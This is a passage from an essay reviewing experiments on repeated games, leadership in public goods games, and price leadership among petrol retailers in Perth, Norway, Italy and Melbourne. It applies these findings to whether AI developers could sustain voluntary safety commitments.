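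In harsher games, risk dominance is still not enough to make most people cooperate. If T were 8 and S were −3, cooperation would become risk dominant at a δ of about 0.82, but only an estimated 27% of players would cooperate there. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that most people cooperate only when cooperation is very robust to strategic uncertainty (doubt about what the other player will do). A leader could therefore still do a lot to get cooperation started, even among firms patient enough to sustain it without one.

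Players in these experiments could still form an opinion of their partner during a game. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed this possibility by having people play against a program that they knew used grim trigger. Participants therefore had nothing to learn about the program's type and no reason to build a reputation with it. The researchers also varied the chance that the game would continue, so that cooperating was profitable in some games and not in others. Some participants showed a persistent bias towards cooperation, which cannot have come from a wish to influence their opponent's beliefs.

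### A month of games

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, find that the payoffs and the length of the game significantly affect how much people cooperate at first. In theory, cooperation should unravel completely when players know the last round, whatever the payoffs. Instead, players learn to cooperate for a certain number of rounds and then defect. The round in which they first defect moves earlier so slowly that an ordinary laboratory session ends long before anyone could tell where it would settle.

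An online experiment in August 2015 ran long enough to test this. It began with 113 people, and 94 of them returned nearly every weekday for four weeks. They played 20 ten-round games a day, each against a randomly chosen, anonymous partner. On the first day, more than 80% of players opened with cooperation, which is unusually high. During the first week, players began to defect earlier and earlier in each game, as the theory predicts. This shift stopped after about the seventh day, and the overall cooperation rate stayed above 84% throughout the month.

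The reason seems to have been a large minority who generally did not defect first. Thirty-six players cooperated for as long as their partner did in at least 80% of their games, and kept doing so although they earned clearly less than the others from the second day onwards. The self-interested majority learned that such people were common. They then did better by cooperating until about the eighth round, because defecting earlier would have meant giving up several rounds of mutual cooperation with a partner who might well be one of the 36.

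The experimenters checked this explanation in a simulation. Without any persistent cooperators, self-interested agents ended up defecting from the first round. When 40% of the population were persistent cooperators, as in the experiment, the self-interested agents settled on defecting around the eighth round and were still doing so after 4,000 games. It took about 10% persistent cooperators to stop cooperation from unravelling completely.

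Nobody in the experiment could identify a persistent cooperator in advance, so none of them had a personal reputation. Cooperation depended instead on everyone's estimate of how many there were. The group could have lost any one of the 36 without noticing. Among a dozen rival firms, losing one persistent cooperator might matter, since 10% of a dozen is about one firm. Participants who earned less than the rest were still paid, whereas a firm that rivals exploited year after year might go out of business. The players may also have guessed that they would meet the same people again. Each pair did meet about eight times over the month, although they could not recognise each other.

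### When players choose their partners

The researchers assigned partners in all these experiments. When people can choose their own partners, they can punish a defector by leaving, but researchers disagree about whether this works without reputation.

In *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) had people play 16 rounds, starting with about four partners each. Cooperating meant paying 50 so that a partner received 100. In some treatments, players could cut links and form new ones after each round, and the researchers varied how much players could find out about potential new partners. When players could change links in every round, almost everyone was cooperating after two or three rounds, even if they knew nothing about the strangers they might link to. The researchers concluded that "cooperation levels are driven purely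 by dynamics", meaning by the freedom to change partners.

Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018) replied in *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* that the players had more information than this suggests. Even in the treatment without reputation, players saw each current partner's last action when they decided whether to cooperate and when they decided whom to drop. A player therefore knew that if she defected, her partners would see it and could replace her.

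The reply relies on an earlier experiment by the same group, *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* (Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2015). In it, 243 people played 25 rounds and could change partners after each one. When they could see only how many of their partners had cooperated, but not which ones, cooperation fell from about 50% to 20%. When they could see everyone's last action, cooperation averaged 49% over the session. Showing the last three or five actions raised it only to 58% or 59%.

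The disagreement is partly about what "reputation" means. Cuesta and colleagues count knowledge of a partner's last move as reputation. Here, reputation means a belief about someone's type, and seeing a partner's last move is monitoring, which tit-for-tat also needs. Their treatment without information therefore removed reciprocity along with reputation, because a player who did not know which partner had defected could neither retaliate against that partner nor leave. The reply is right that cooperation needs information about conduct, but it does not show that people have to form beliefs about each other's type.

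Melamed and colleagues' experiment shows that cooperation can reach a very high level when only current partners see what a player does. This may depend on who is playing, however. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, which also withheld information about potential partners, found that changing partners promoted cooperation only in networks that included "prosocial" players, who are inclined to care about others' payoffs.

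For a firm worried about its name across an industry, the more important question is whether cooperation depends on outsiders knowing how it treated a rival. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, tested this with 156 people who played repeated games in pairs within groups of six. In one condition players knew only about their own games, and in the other they saw the outcome of every game in the group. The extra information did not increase cooperation. But Gallo and Yan (2015), in *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, found that when people could choose their partners, knowing everyone's record was crucial to a high level of cooperation. A plausible reason for the difference is that a record is more useful to people who can use it to choose a better partner. Competitors seldom choose one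 another, so Corten and colleagues' design is probably closer to their situation, although firms do choose partners for joint research.

Someone also has to supply the information about others. Nesterov (2023), in *Experimental investigations on information transmission and cooperation in an indefinitely repeated dilemma*, describes experiments in which people kept changing partners and could report what the last one had done. When reporting was free, most people reported and their groups cooperated well. When it cost money, few did, and cooperation suffered if only the partner's next opponent saw the report. Groups could still build cooperation if the reports went into a public record, because even rare reports accumulated. A trade association that keeps such a record may help an industry in the same way, even if its members seldom report one another.

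### From students to firms

Firms make decisions in groups, and groups may think more strategically than individuals. Cox and colleagues report that Kagel and McGee had teams of two play finitely repeated games and recorded their private discussions. The teams cooperated less than individuals at first but more as they gained experience. They discussed when their opponents would defect and planned to defect one round earlier. They showed little concern for fairness and did not discuss seeming more cooperative than they were. This is some evidence that the results from individuals are not just a product of their good nature, although teams of two students are very different from a board of directors.

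The stakes are also much smaller than those firms face. Participants earned about $27 on average at Ohio State and a little over €9 at Tilburg, and those who finished the month-long experiment earned about $107. A firm deciding whether to drop an expensive safeguard may face a larger temptation relative to everything else it cares about, and Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates suggest that larger temptations reduce cooperation considerably.

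The games at Tilburg lasted fewer than three rounds on average, and even the month-long experiment used ten-round games that took a couple of minutes each. In games this short, nobody's costs or management change, and a defection is obvious as soon as it happens. Rival firms may need months to find out that one of them has defected, and by then the defector may have a new chief executive. The other firms then have to judge how well the defector's record predicts what its new management will do. Players in these experiments never faced that problem.

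## Laboratory experiments on leaders who go first, fade or depart

In the Ohio State and Tilburg experiments, each first mover had only one partner, and the researchers did not compare play with and without a first mover. Other experimenters have made this comparison in groups, usually with a public goods game.

In a typical version, each of four players gets 20 tokens a round, decides how many to give to a group project, and keeps the rest. Each player then earns 0.4 tokens for every token in the project, so a player who gives a token loses 0.6 on net, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Each player earns 20 if everyone keeps everything and 32 if everyone gives everything. But a player who keeps all her tokens while the other three give all of theirs earns 44.

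Experimenters usually add a leader by picking one player at random to give first and showing the others the amount before they choose. In Hermalin's theory, followers copy a leader who knows more than they do. In these experiments the leader knows no more than the followers, so her example has to work in some other way, for instance by changing what the followers expect of one another.

### How much an example is worth

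Leaders raise contributions on average, though not in every experiment. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021), in *Leading-by-Example*, pooled data from 14 experiments in which groups of three, four or six stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds. Players gave 51% of their tokens in groups with a leader and 38% in groups without one. The gain was 11 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the experiments. Leaders gave 60% of their tokens and followers 48%, so followers gave 80% as much as leaders. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, similarly found that followers give about 79% of what their leader gives.

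The gain shrinks in larger groups. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply that a leader adds about 17 points in a group of three, 11 in a group of four and almost nothing in a group of six. Only two of the experiments used groups of six, so this is weak evidence about how a leader would affect a dozen rival firms. But it counts against the earlier argument that a conspicuous leader should help more in a large group.

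Contributions decline even with a leader. In the pooled data, they fell by about 0.9 points a round without a leader and 0.4 with one, but this difference is not significant if one of the experiments is left out. The leader's effect on the overall level of contributions is more robust.

Leaders earn less than their followers, which Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, call the "leader's curse". Leading can still be worthwhile. Suppose a leader gives all 20 tokens, two followers match her and the third gives nothing. The leader earns 24 and the free rider 44. She may resent this, but she would earn only 20 if her withdrawal led everyone to stop. With just one follower she would earn 16, so she would do better to stop contributing. Eisenkopf and Kölpin use a similar argument to explain why leaders do not reduce their contributions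 faster than followers do.

If followers relied on one person's record, rotating the leader's role should reduce cooperation. Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, found no significant difference between fixed and rotating leaders in groups of four that played 16 rounds. In the pooled data, however, groups with changing leaders gave 13 to 17 points less. The pooled comparison is partly between different experiments, so something other than rotation may explain the gap. Güth and colleagues also found that leaders raised contributions more when they could exclude a member from the group. When groups could choose whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to install one, although groups with leaders did much better.

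### How the leader's influence fades

Gächter and Renner's experiment helps explain why a good example wears off. They studied 24 groups of four, half of them with a leader, for ten rounds and asked players each round to predict what the others would give. Leaders made no significant difference to cooperation overall. Players gave 9.6 of their 20 tokens with a leader and 10.2 without.

In the first round, followers knew only the leader's contribution, and it strongly influenced what they expected of each other. In later rounds, they could also remember what the other followers had given. Each extra token from the leader then raised a follower's prediction of the others' contributions by 0.37 tokens, while each extra token the other followers had given in the previous round raised it by 0.52. If a leader gives ten tokens more than before but the other followers have just given ten fewer, a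 follower's prediction therefore falls by about 1.5 tokens.

Groups that started badly therefore tended to stay bad, even if the leader later tried harder. For a given prediction about the others, players gave nearly the same amount whether or not they had a leader. The published version, *Leaders as role models and 'belief managers' in social dilemmas* (Gächter and Renner, 2018), describes leaders as managers of belief. Gächter and Renner measured beliefs about what the other followers would do, not about the leader's type. This gives some support to the idea that shared expectations can take over from a leader, but in this experiment those expectations then declined.

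In *Vanishing leadership and declining reciprocity in a sequential contribution experiment*, Figuieres, Masclet and Willinger (2012) had all members of a group choose their contributions one after another, in an order that changed at random every round. Choosing in sequence made no difference by itself, but players gave more when they could see what earlier players had given. The leadership effect vanished within each round as the turn passed along the sequence, which is a different decline from the one discussed above. Group size did not significantly affect contributions.

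Letting people volunteer to lead does not prevent the decline either. Préget, Nguyen-Van and Willinger (2016) found that someone volunteered in almost every round and that volunteers always gave more than their followers. Conditional cooperators were more likely to volunteer than free riders. Contributions still fell over time, as they usually do in these games.

### When the leader leaves

People can contribute less when their leaders keep changing groups than when they have no leader. Angelova, Güth and Kocher (2019), in *Leadership in a Public Goods Experiment with Permanent and Temporary Members*, formed groups of four in which two members stayed for all ten rounds and two moved to a different group after every round. When everyone chose at the same time, players gave an average of 11.5 of their 20 tokens. They gave 10.2 when the two permanent members went first, which is not a significant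 change, and 7.5 when the two temporary members went first.

Temporary members gave little at first when they led, and the permanent members gave less in response. For each extra token that the temporary leaders gave, a permanent member gave about 0.8 more. The two permanent members had the most to gain from building up cooperation with each other, but each hardly reacted to what the other had given in the previous round, although they did react when all four members chose at the same time. With only six independent sets of players in each condition, the size of the effect is uncertain. Everyone also knew that these leaders were temporary, and an established leader whose departure surprises its rivals may have a different effect.

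Harrell (2019), in *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions*, studied what followers do after the leader's role ends. Groups of four first played nine rounds of a public goods game without punishment. In the next nine rounds, a randomly chosen leader could punish the others in 28 of the groups, while in another 27 everyone could punish everyone. Harrell then had the players play one more round, without warning, in which nobody could punish or see what anyone else had given.

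Followers gave more in this last round if their leader had been generous. When a leader had given one extra token in each of the nine rounds, her followers later gave about half a token more. How much she had punished them made no significant difference. Leaders also had more lasting influence than ordinary members, for better and for worse. Harrell's estimates imply that a leader had to be giving about 16 of her 20 tokens at the end of her term for her followers to give more afterwards than people in the groups where everyone could punish. (This compares her with an ordinary member who was giving the same amount.)

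The leader seems to have left followers with a habit of giving. Once Harrell controls for followers' own contributions during the leader's term, the leader's contributions no longer predict what followers gave afterwards. Harrell also points out that a leader does not need to be a prosocial type to have this effect, as long as she cooperates, since followers saw what she gave and did not need to know why.

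This does not prove that norms outlive leaders, for two reasons. First, Harrell assigned the role of leader at random, but not the leader's generosity, and a leader may give more because her followers are cooperative. Controlling for what each group gave in the first nine rounds reduces this problem but does not remove it. Second, the test lasted only one round, and people might give once more out of habit, then stop when they see others keeping their tokens.

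An experiment in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record their plans in advance, comes closer to testing this question. Three contributors and a leader interact for 20 rounds. After round 10, half the groups get a new leader and the rest keep theirs, while the contributors stay together. The new leader has the same powers as the old one but does not see how the old one treated each contributor. In the groups with a new leader, the contributors can no longer rely on their opinion of the old leader's type, but they still know a good deal about each other.

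In each round, contributors choose an effort from 0 to 100. The leader sees the average and a signal of each person's effort that is correct 70% of the time, and can then reward or punish people at a cost to herself. The main measure is the change in average effort between rounds 8–10 and rounds 11–13. The plan is to have at least 80 groups, which would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference if results vary between groups as much as they did in the pilot. But that estimate of variation comes from only four groups. The experiment was still running in June 2026.

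If effort falls when the leader changes, it may be because the contributors trusted the old leader, or only because they don't know what standard the new one will apply. The researchers plan to ask them about both fairness and predictability, which should help separate these explanations. If effort does not fall, that will be evidence that one leader can replace another, but not that the group could do without one. The leader in this experiment makes no effort herself. To learn about a firm that goes first, researchers would need to run the same test with a leader who contributes, and add groups in which nobody takes over.

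### Starting again after cooperation has declined

Sometimes the leader stays but cooperation has to begin again, as when a commitment expires. In *Not just like starting over* (Brandts, Rott and Solà, 2015), 52 groups of four played 36 rounds in three parts of 12. Each player had 40 tokens a round, and one player in each group led throughout. After rounds 12 and 24, some groups went straight on to the next part, while in others the leader first sent the followers a written message in her own words. The table shows the average number of tokens given.

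| | Rounds 1–12 | Rounds 13–24 | Rounds 25–36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New start only: leaders | 21.9 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| New start only: followers | 18.4 | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| Leader's message: leaders | 23.3 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| Leader's message: followers | 18.4 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

Leaders who could not send a message gave about the same amount in all three parts, but their followers' giving fell from 84% of the leader's amount at first to 62% by the last part. A steady good example was therefore not enough to sustain the followers' cooperation. When leaders could send messages, followers gave 93% of what their leader gave in the second part and 95% in the third.

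The leaders who wrote these messages had not been especially generous. They had given 58% of their tokens in the first part, and cooperation had usually declined while they led. Yet two messages, 12 rounds apart, led to a large and lasting recovery. In other groups, an outside expert explained on the screen why cooperation usually declines and recommended that followers give at least as much as their leader. Those groups did no better than the ones that only started again.

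Brandts and colleagues did not have an ordinary follower write the message, so it is hard to say how much its effect depended on coming from the leader. A follower might have done just as well by proposing a number that everyone could aim for. For rival firms that have to renew a commitment, the result suggests that somebody should state the next step clearly, and that repeating last year's example may not be enough. Firms that discuss prices this way would usually be breaking competition law, but firms that discuss safeguards may have more freedom.

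### Who leads well

Leaders who reason better seem to sustain more cooperation. Drouvelis and Pearce (2023), in *Leadership under the shadow of the future*, studied a public goods game with one leader, one follower and no fixed last round. Each player wrote a complete plan for responding to anything the other might do and took a 36-question test of abstract reasoning. Leaders were about one percentage point less likely to plan to free ride for each extra point they scored on the test.

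High scorers differed from low scorers in how they planned to play after the opening move. As leaders, they opened no more generously and did not expect significantly different behaviour from their followers. Among followers, high scorers were less likely to use a plan like grim trigger, so a leader who lapsed once would have had a better chance of recovering their cooperation. About half of all players used plans resembling tit-for-tat, whatever their score.

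Drouvelis and Pearce then matched these plans against each other in more than 9,000 simulated games. Pairs in which both players had above-average scores contributed and earned more than pairs in which both had below-average scores. The leader's score affected the follower's contributions and earnings more than the follower's score affected the leader's. People made these plans before they had any experience of the game, and experience changes behaviour a lot in other repeated games.

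How a group chooses its leader may matter less. *Leader-Selection Mechanisms and Matching Protocols in Public Goods Games* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of selecting a leader and found no significant general difference between them. Having a leader did not raise contributions across the board either.

### When following is in one's own interest

Cooperation is much easier to sustain in a coordination game than in a public goods game once the leader or the incentive that produced it is gone. In a coordination game, a follower does best by matching the others. In a public goods game, a follower who gives a token gets back only 0.4 or 0.5 of it, whatever the others do.

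Suppose four firms share a computer network that is only as secure as its least careful member. Each unit of care costs a firm 5, and every firm gains 6 for each unit supplied by the least careful firm. A firm that supplies ten units pays 50. It gains 60 if the other three also supply ten each, but nothing if even one of them supplies none. A firm choosing between ten units and none should therefore supply ten only if it is at least 83% confident that all the others will. Firms that start out doubting each other can easily get stuck supplying no care.

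Suppose a government adds a bonus that raises the gain from 6 to 10. A firm then needs only 50% confidence, so the group may start to cooperate. After several successful rounds, each firm may be 95% sure of the others. The government can then withdraw the bonus, because 95% is more than the 83% a firm needs without it. But if the gain fell below 5, cooperation would end even if the firms fully trusted each other.

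Brandts and Cooper (2006) tested this idea in *A Change Would Do You Good*. Groups played a game of this kind and usually fell into low effort while the bonus was small. Raising the bonus improved coordination, but a large increase worked no better than a small one. When the experimenters later cut the bonus, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there, so the players' experience of each other was enough to sustain the cooperation that the bonus had started.

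A leader can have the same effect as the bonus by changing what people expect. *The power of leadership in changing social norms in heterogeneous societies* (Galeotti, Krutaj and Villeval, 2026) studied groups whose members gradually came to dislike an old norm, some faster than others. Anyone who abandoned the norm alone faced strong pressure to conform. Without a leader, a minority whose preferences changed quickly could not overturn the norm. When such people were the majority, most groups without a leader did abandon it, but the transition was very costly.

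When the experimenters selected the leaders, groups moved to the better norm at lower cost, whichever kind of member was in the majority. The timing of the move depended on the leader, because some acted on their own preferences and others waited until the majority preferred the change. In a follow-up experiment, leaders paid more attention to the majority when members could talk to each other. Members lose little by following such a leader if everyone else follows too, so these results are better evidence about starting a norm than about keeping one that members are tempted to break.

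Rival firms face that temptation, but grim trigger can turn their dilemma into a coordination game if they are patient enough. In the public goods game with 20 tokens, the threshold for the discount factor is (44 − 32)/(44 − 20), or 1/2, the same as in the two-firm game.

The public goods experiments that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled lasted for a set number of rounds, so in theory grim trigger could not have sustained cooperation. The experiments probably make cooperation look more fragile than it would be among patient firms that don't know when their race will end. The declining contributions may be a better guide to firms that expect the race to finish soon, or that cannot tell whether their rivals are still cooperating.

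## Price leadership among petrol retailers and other rival sellers

Petrol retailers can find out within a day, and often within minutes, whether their rivals are still cooperating, and they compete with no known end date. Economists have collected millions of their prices, dated to the day or the minute, so they can see which chain moved first, which followed, and what happened when the leader stopped. Cartel prosecutions are less useful here because they mostly involve firms that talked to one another, and Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, point out that such cases do not reveal how collusion emerges.

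This kind of cooperation harms buyers, who pay more for the same petrol. Andreoli-Versbach and Franck (2013) argue in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that tacit collusion, in which firms coordinate without talking, reduces welfare about as much as explicit collusion.

### Thursday price rises in Perth

Perth, in Western Australia, has about 1.7 million people. Between 2005 and 2015 BP ran 22% of its petrol stations, and Caltex, Woolworths and Coles ran 14–16% each. A state programme called Fuelwatch requires retailers to submit each day's prices by 2 pm the day before and keep to them for 24 hours, and the government publishes all the prices online. The chains therefore set their prices at the same time and soon learn what everyone else chose, as in the simplest repeated games. Byrne and de Roos analysed 1.6 million of these prices, from 2001 to the start of 2015.

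Prices moved in cycles. A station raised its price by about 11 cents a litre in one day, and then the stations undercut one another by about a cent a day until margins were thin again. Every chain gained when they all raised prices together, but the first to raise its price lost customers while it waited for the others to follow, so leading carried a strategic risk. BP took this risk repeatedly and restarted the cycle after three disruptions between 2004 and 2009.

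In April 2009 BP began to raise its prices on Wednesdays, and the other chains followed on Thursdays. In August Caltex started waiting until Friday, and all the others except BP did the same. BP kept to Wednesdays for another four months, although this left it 10–15% more expensive than its rivals for two days every week. In December it moved to Fridays too. Without a leader, the cycle was unstable until February.

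BP settled the timing of price rises in March 2010 by skipping its Wednesday rise for one week and raising prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The following week Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all raised theirs on Thursday, while BP went back to leading on Wednesday at some of its stations. That month the chains also began to converge on daily cuts of exactly 2 cents, which BP had tried the year before.

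Thursday rises and 2-cent cuts became focal points, meaning choices that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Because prices fell by 2 cents on each of the other six days, Thursday's price determined the price for the rest of the week. BP showed its rivals what to charge on Thursday through its leading stations' prices on Wednesday. In at least 90% of weeks, each rival's typical Thursday price matched those Wednesday prices exactly. BP could therefore raise margins across the city by charging a little more on Wednesdays, and it gradually did.

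Perth's average margin was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were also rising elsewhere in Australia, so BP's leadership explains only part of the increase. Relative to other Australian cities, Perth's margin rose by 1 to 3.5 cents, or 19–64%, depending on the comparison period.

### What happened when BP stopped leading

BP sometimes stopped leading for a single week, apparently to see what the others would do. Few laboratory experiments have tried this.

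| When BP did not lead | What the other large chains did |
|---|---|
| December 2009 to February 2010 | The cycle became unstable |
| One week in 2010, about ten weeks after the March change | Caltex raised prices on Thursday, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday |
| Two separate weeks in 2011 | They raised prices on Thursday |
| From August 2012, after three more trial weeks | They kept raising prices on Thursdays until the data end in January 2015 |

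So BP had to lead at first, but about two and a half years later it no longer had to. The chains became less precise without its Wednesday signal, but they still set 91% of their Thursday prices within 2 cents of the median and corrected most mistakes the next day. A station that had charged 2 cents too much on Thursday typically cut its price by 4 cents on Friday instead of the usual 2. Byrne and de Roos looked for a firm that had replaced BP as the reference point but did not find one. Even so, Thursday margins kept growing at much the same rate as when BP was leading, from about 16 cents to 19 cents.

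BP's rivals seem to have needed it to keep naming the day and the price until they had learned to manage without it. Their opinion of BP's type does not explain the pattern well. When Coles and Woolworths failed to move in 2010, BP had just led reliably for ten weeks, so they had no obvious reason to think worse of it, but they lacked a signal of the day and the price. BP's long record of leading may still have helped them understand what it was doing in March 2010.

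The Perth data cannot show what would have happened if BP had lost its rivals' trust, because BP kept raising its prices with everyone else after it stopped leading. BP also chose when to step back, presumably once it expected the others to cope without its lead. Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out that the firms also talked privately. But the 2009 dispute does show that a lapse by a firm other than the leader can matter too, since Caltex, with 16% of the stations, started it by waiting one more day.

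BP also made it cheaper over time to lead price increases. In April 2009 nearly all its stations raised prices on Wednesdays. By January 2011 only 12 to 16 did, and in 2012 the number was usually ten or fewer. From 2011 BP changed the leading stations every four weeks, which kept any one station from becoming known as expensive.

### Leaders in Norway and Italy

Tveito (2019), in *Coordination and price leadership in an unregulated environment*, studied nearly all Norwegian petrol stations from 2004 to 2017, using prices timed to the minute. Norwegian stations can change their prices whenever they like. The largest chain, which Tveito calls Chain A, had 30–35% of the market and began to raise its prices at the same time every Monday. The others followed within a few hours from the first week, and Chain A led the Monday rises for the next 13 years.

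These Monday rises probably did not increase margins at first. Chain A also tried to introduce a second rise on Thursdays, but gave up after several attempts in which at least one rival did not follow. Over a later four-year period, all four national chains led second rises at some point, and 65% of the attempts failed. Chain A's long record of leading on Mondays had not, by then, been enough to make a second weekly rise dependable.

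A different chain, Chain C, made the second weekly rise regular. It took over stations from a competitor in late 2008, and its market share grew from about 23% to 29%. A few months later it began to raise prices every Thursday, and from then on the other chains always followed. Both weekly rises continued for more than eight years, and margins were 8–18% higher than when the second rise was irregular. Tveito thinks Chain C's greater size made it more willing and able to lead. Second rises had also failed less often in earlier periods when one chain led them regularly, so part of the benefit may have come from the chains knowing who would lead.

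Because Norway's leaders never withdrew, we cannot tell whether the others still needed them. They had little reason to withdraw. Tveito estimates that a chain lost about 0.6% in market share by leading a second rise, but earned margins up to 41% higher for the rest of the week if the rise succeeded. In Perth, where prices were fixed for 24 hours, a chain lost more by leading, and BP had more to gain from handing over the lead.

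On 6 October 2004 ENI, the leader of Italy's petrol market with a share of about 35%, publicly committed to changing its prices less often and by larger amounts. Its average price change went from 1% every 6 days to 5.8% every 16 days. Andreoli-Versbach and Franck (2013), in *Endogenous Price Commitment, Sticky and Leadership Pricing*, found that its rivals began to align their prices with ENI's about five weeks after the announcement. On the day ENI changed its price, its rivals' prices differed from it by 4.6% on average, but three days later they had almost closed the gap. Italian prices rose by about 3% relative to those in eight other European countries.

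ENI's rivals only needed to expect it to hold its price for a couple of weeks, which they could check every day. They did not need to believe that it was committed by nature. A price that rarely changes also makes it easy to spot anyone who departs from it. However, the data end in May 2005, after ENI had changed its price only ten times under the new policy. They show how a leader started cooperation but give little evidence of whether it would have survived without ENI. The Italian competition authority later investigated, found no evidence of direct communication, and closed the case without finding an infringement after the firms agreed to make their prices less transparent.

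Rival firms can sometimes take turns leading, or coordinate without a leader. Andreoli-Versbach and Franck describe Wang's study of an Australian market where one large firm had always raised prices first. After a new law required firms to set their prices simultaneously once a day, which made leading more costly, the firms took turns raising prices first. Andreoli-Versbach and Franck also review work by Knittel and Stango, who found that a legal price ceiling in the American credit card market could serve as a focal point even when it was not binding.

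### When Coles lost sight of its rivals

Retailers in Melbourne could watch each other even more closely than those in Perth. The five largest chains subscribed to a platform, run by a company called Informed Sources, where they shared the price at each of their stations every 15 or 30 minutes. Drivers could not see these data.

Even with such good information, the chains took years to agree on a pattern. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports David Byrne's research on the period from 2007 to 2013. BP and Coles led price rises, and Woolworths followed a few hours late to win customers in the meantime. The leaders tolerated short delays to keep Woolworths cooperating. When the delays grew too long, the dominant retailer let prices collapse, and once charged less than the wholesale cost for four weeks. Byrne interprets this as both a punishment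 and a message to Woolworths that two extra hours were too many. The chains eventually settled on a system in which a few stations signal each rise in advance. Margins were then about 30% higher than at the start.

In August 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Informed Sources and the five chains to court. Under the settlement, Coles left the platform in April 2016 and Informed Sources had to offer its data to app developers, though none used the data. The ACCC expected price rises to become harder to coordinate because Coles and its rivals would no longer see each other's prices. But Informed Sources sent drivers around Melbourne every day to record prices at about three-quarters of Coles's stations. The other four chains could therefore still see Coles's prices, but Coles had no easy way to see theirs.

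In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) treat this as a natural experiment. Margins rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, an increase of roughly 50%. Coles could no longer react quickly, so it changed its prices less often. Its rivals could then raise theirs without worrying that Coles would immediately undercut them. Coles lost a third of its market share and its profits grew by only 4%, while its rivals' profits grew by 38–77%. The settlement was meant to promote competition, but after it the chains together earned an estimated A$33 million a year more than before.

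Price rises also remained just as well coordinated. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024), in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, report that prices took 5.57 days to go from the bottom of the cycle to the top before Coles left the platform and 5.60 days afterwards. The probability that a Coles station raised its price the day before the market as a whole went from 19% to 41%. Losing the platform's information had turned Coles into the leader, although nothing suggests that its rivals' opinion of it had improved.

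Their model explains why. Suppose a chain earns 2 a day while all prices are low and 4 once every chain has raised its price. If only some have raised their prices, those chains earn nothing and the others earn 3. The last chain will always raise its price, because 4 is more than 3. The second-to-last knows this and raises its price too, and so on back to the first. Although Coles could not see the other chains' prices, it knew they could see its own, so it could raise its price and expect them to follow.

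Now suppose that two chains are blind, so neither can count on the other to notice its move. A chain that raises its price gains 1 if the other blind chain also raises its price and loses 2 if not, so it must be at least 67% confident that the other will. If it thinks the chances are even, it leaves its price low. Byrne and colleagues therefore suggest that the ACCC might have disrupted the price rises by removing two chains, provided that leading was costly enough, but nobody has tested this remedy. If a chain that led alone earned 1.5 instead of nothing, it would need to be only 33% confident, and removing two chains might not help.

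Three of the researchers had worked on the case. The ACCC had hired David Byrne and Leslie Marx as experts, and 7-Eleven, one of the five chains, had hired Nicolas de Roos. It is somewhat reassuring that experts from both sides wrote the papers together, but none of the three was an outsider to the case.

### How quickly rivals find out

The Coles case suggests that who can see whom matters a good deal. It also matters how soon they see it. Grim trigger, as described so far, begins one round after a defection, but a real defector may go unnoticed for much longer. Let the payoffs in the two-firm game be yearly rates, let δ be the weight on next year, and let L be the number of years before the rival finds out and responds. A defector earns T until then and P afterwards. Cooperation holds if

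R ≥ (1 − δᴸ)T + δᴸP,

which rearranges to

δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the right-hand side is 1/2, so a firm with a δ of 0.72 will cooperate if its rival would respond within about 2.1 years. If δ is only 0.5, perhaps because the rivalry may soon end, the firm will cooperate only if its rival would respond within one year.

Quick detection also lets firms resist much larger temptations. The table shows how large T can be before a firm defects, with δ held at 0.72, R at 3 and P at 1.

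| Time before the rival responds | Largest T at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| One day | About 2,200 |
| One week | About 320 |
| One year | 8.1 |
| Two years | 5.2 |

Petrol retailers have a strong temptation to undercut each other. Byrne and de Roos cite an estimate that undercutting by 1% increases a station's sales by roughly 20%. But rivals see the lower price within a day and can match it within a week, which helps explain how the retailers manage to cooperate.

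Rivals can see and respond to a price cut more easily than a cut in safety effort. If a developer spends fewer hours testing a model, its rivals may not find out for a year, or ever. Even if they do, retaliation is unattractive. A price war at least benefits customers, but developers who punished a rival by dropping their own safeguards would expose everyone, including themselves, to more danger.

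Delay is a particular problem. Byrne and colleagues note that firms can easily tell when a rival charges less than the target price, but have no agreed deadline for following a price rise. Caltex in Perth and Woolworths in Melbourne both exploited this by following late instead of refusing to follow. A developer could similarly keep promising a safeguard and postponing it, and its rivals would have trouble saying when it had defected.

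The domino effect may not carry over to developers either. It works because the last chain earns more by raising its price than by keeping it low. The last developer without a safeguard may earn more by continuing without it, as in the prisoner's dilemma, unless the others can detect this and respond.

BP's methods probably transfer better. It proposed a rule simple enough that everyone could see whether the others were following it, lowered the cost of leading, and stepped back for a week at a time to see whether the rule would hold. Developers could similarly promise to publish certain test results on the day they release a model. That promise is much easier to check than a promise to test adequately. They can also explain their proposals in words, within the limits of competition law, whereas BP had to rely on its prices.

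But BP had about 170 weeks to teach its rivals the rule, and the Thursday rule stayed the same each week. A developer that revised its safeguards twice a year would need about 85 years for as many repetitions, and the safeguards would keep changing. A leader in safety may therefore have to keep proposing the next step for much longer than BP did.

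## Voluntary industry codes that lasted and codes that collapsed

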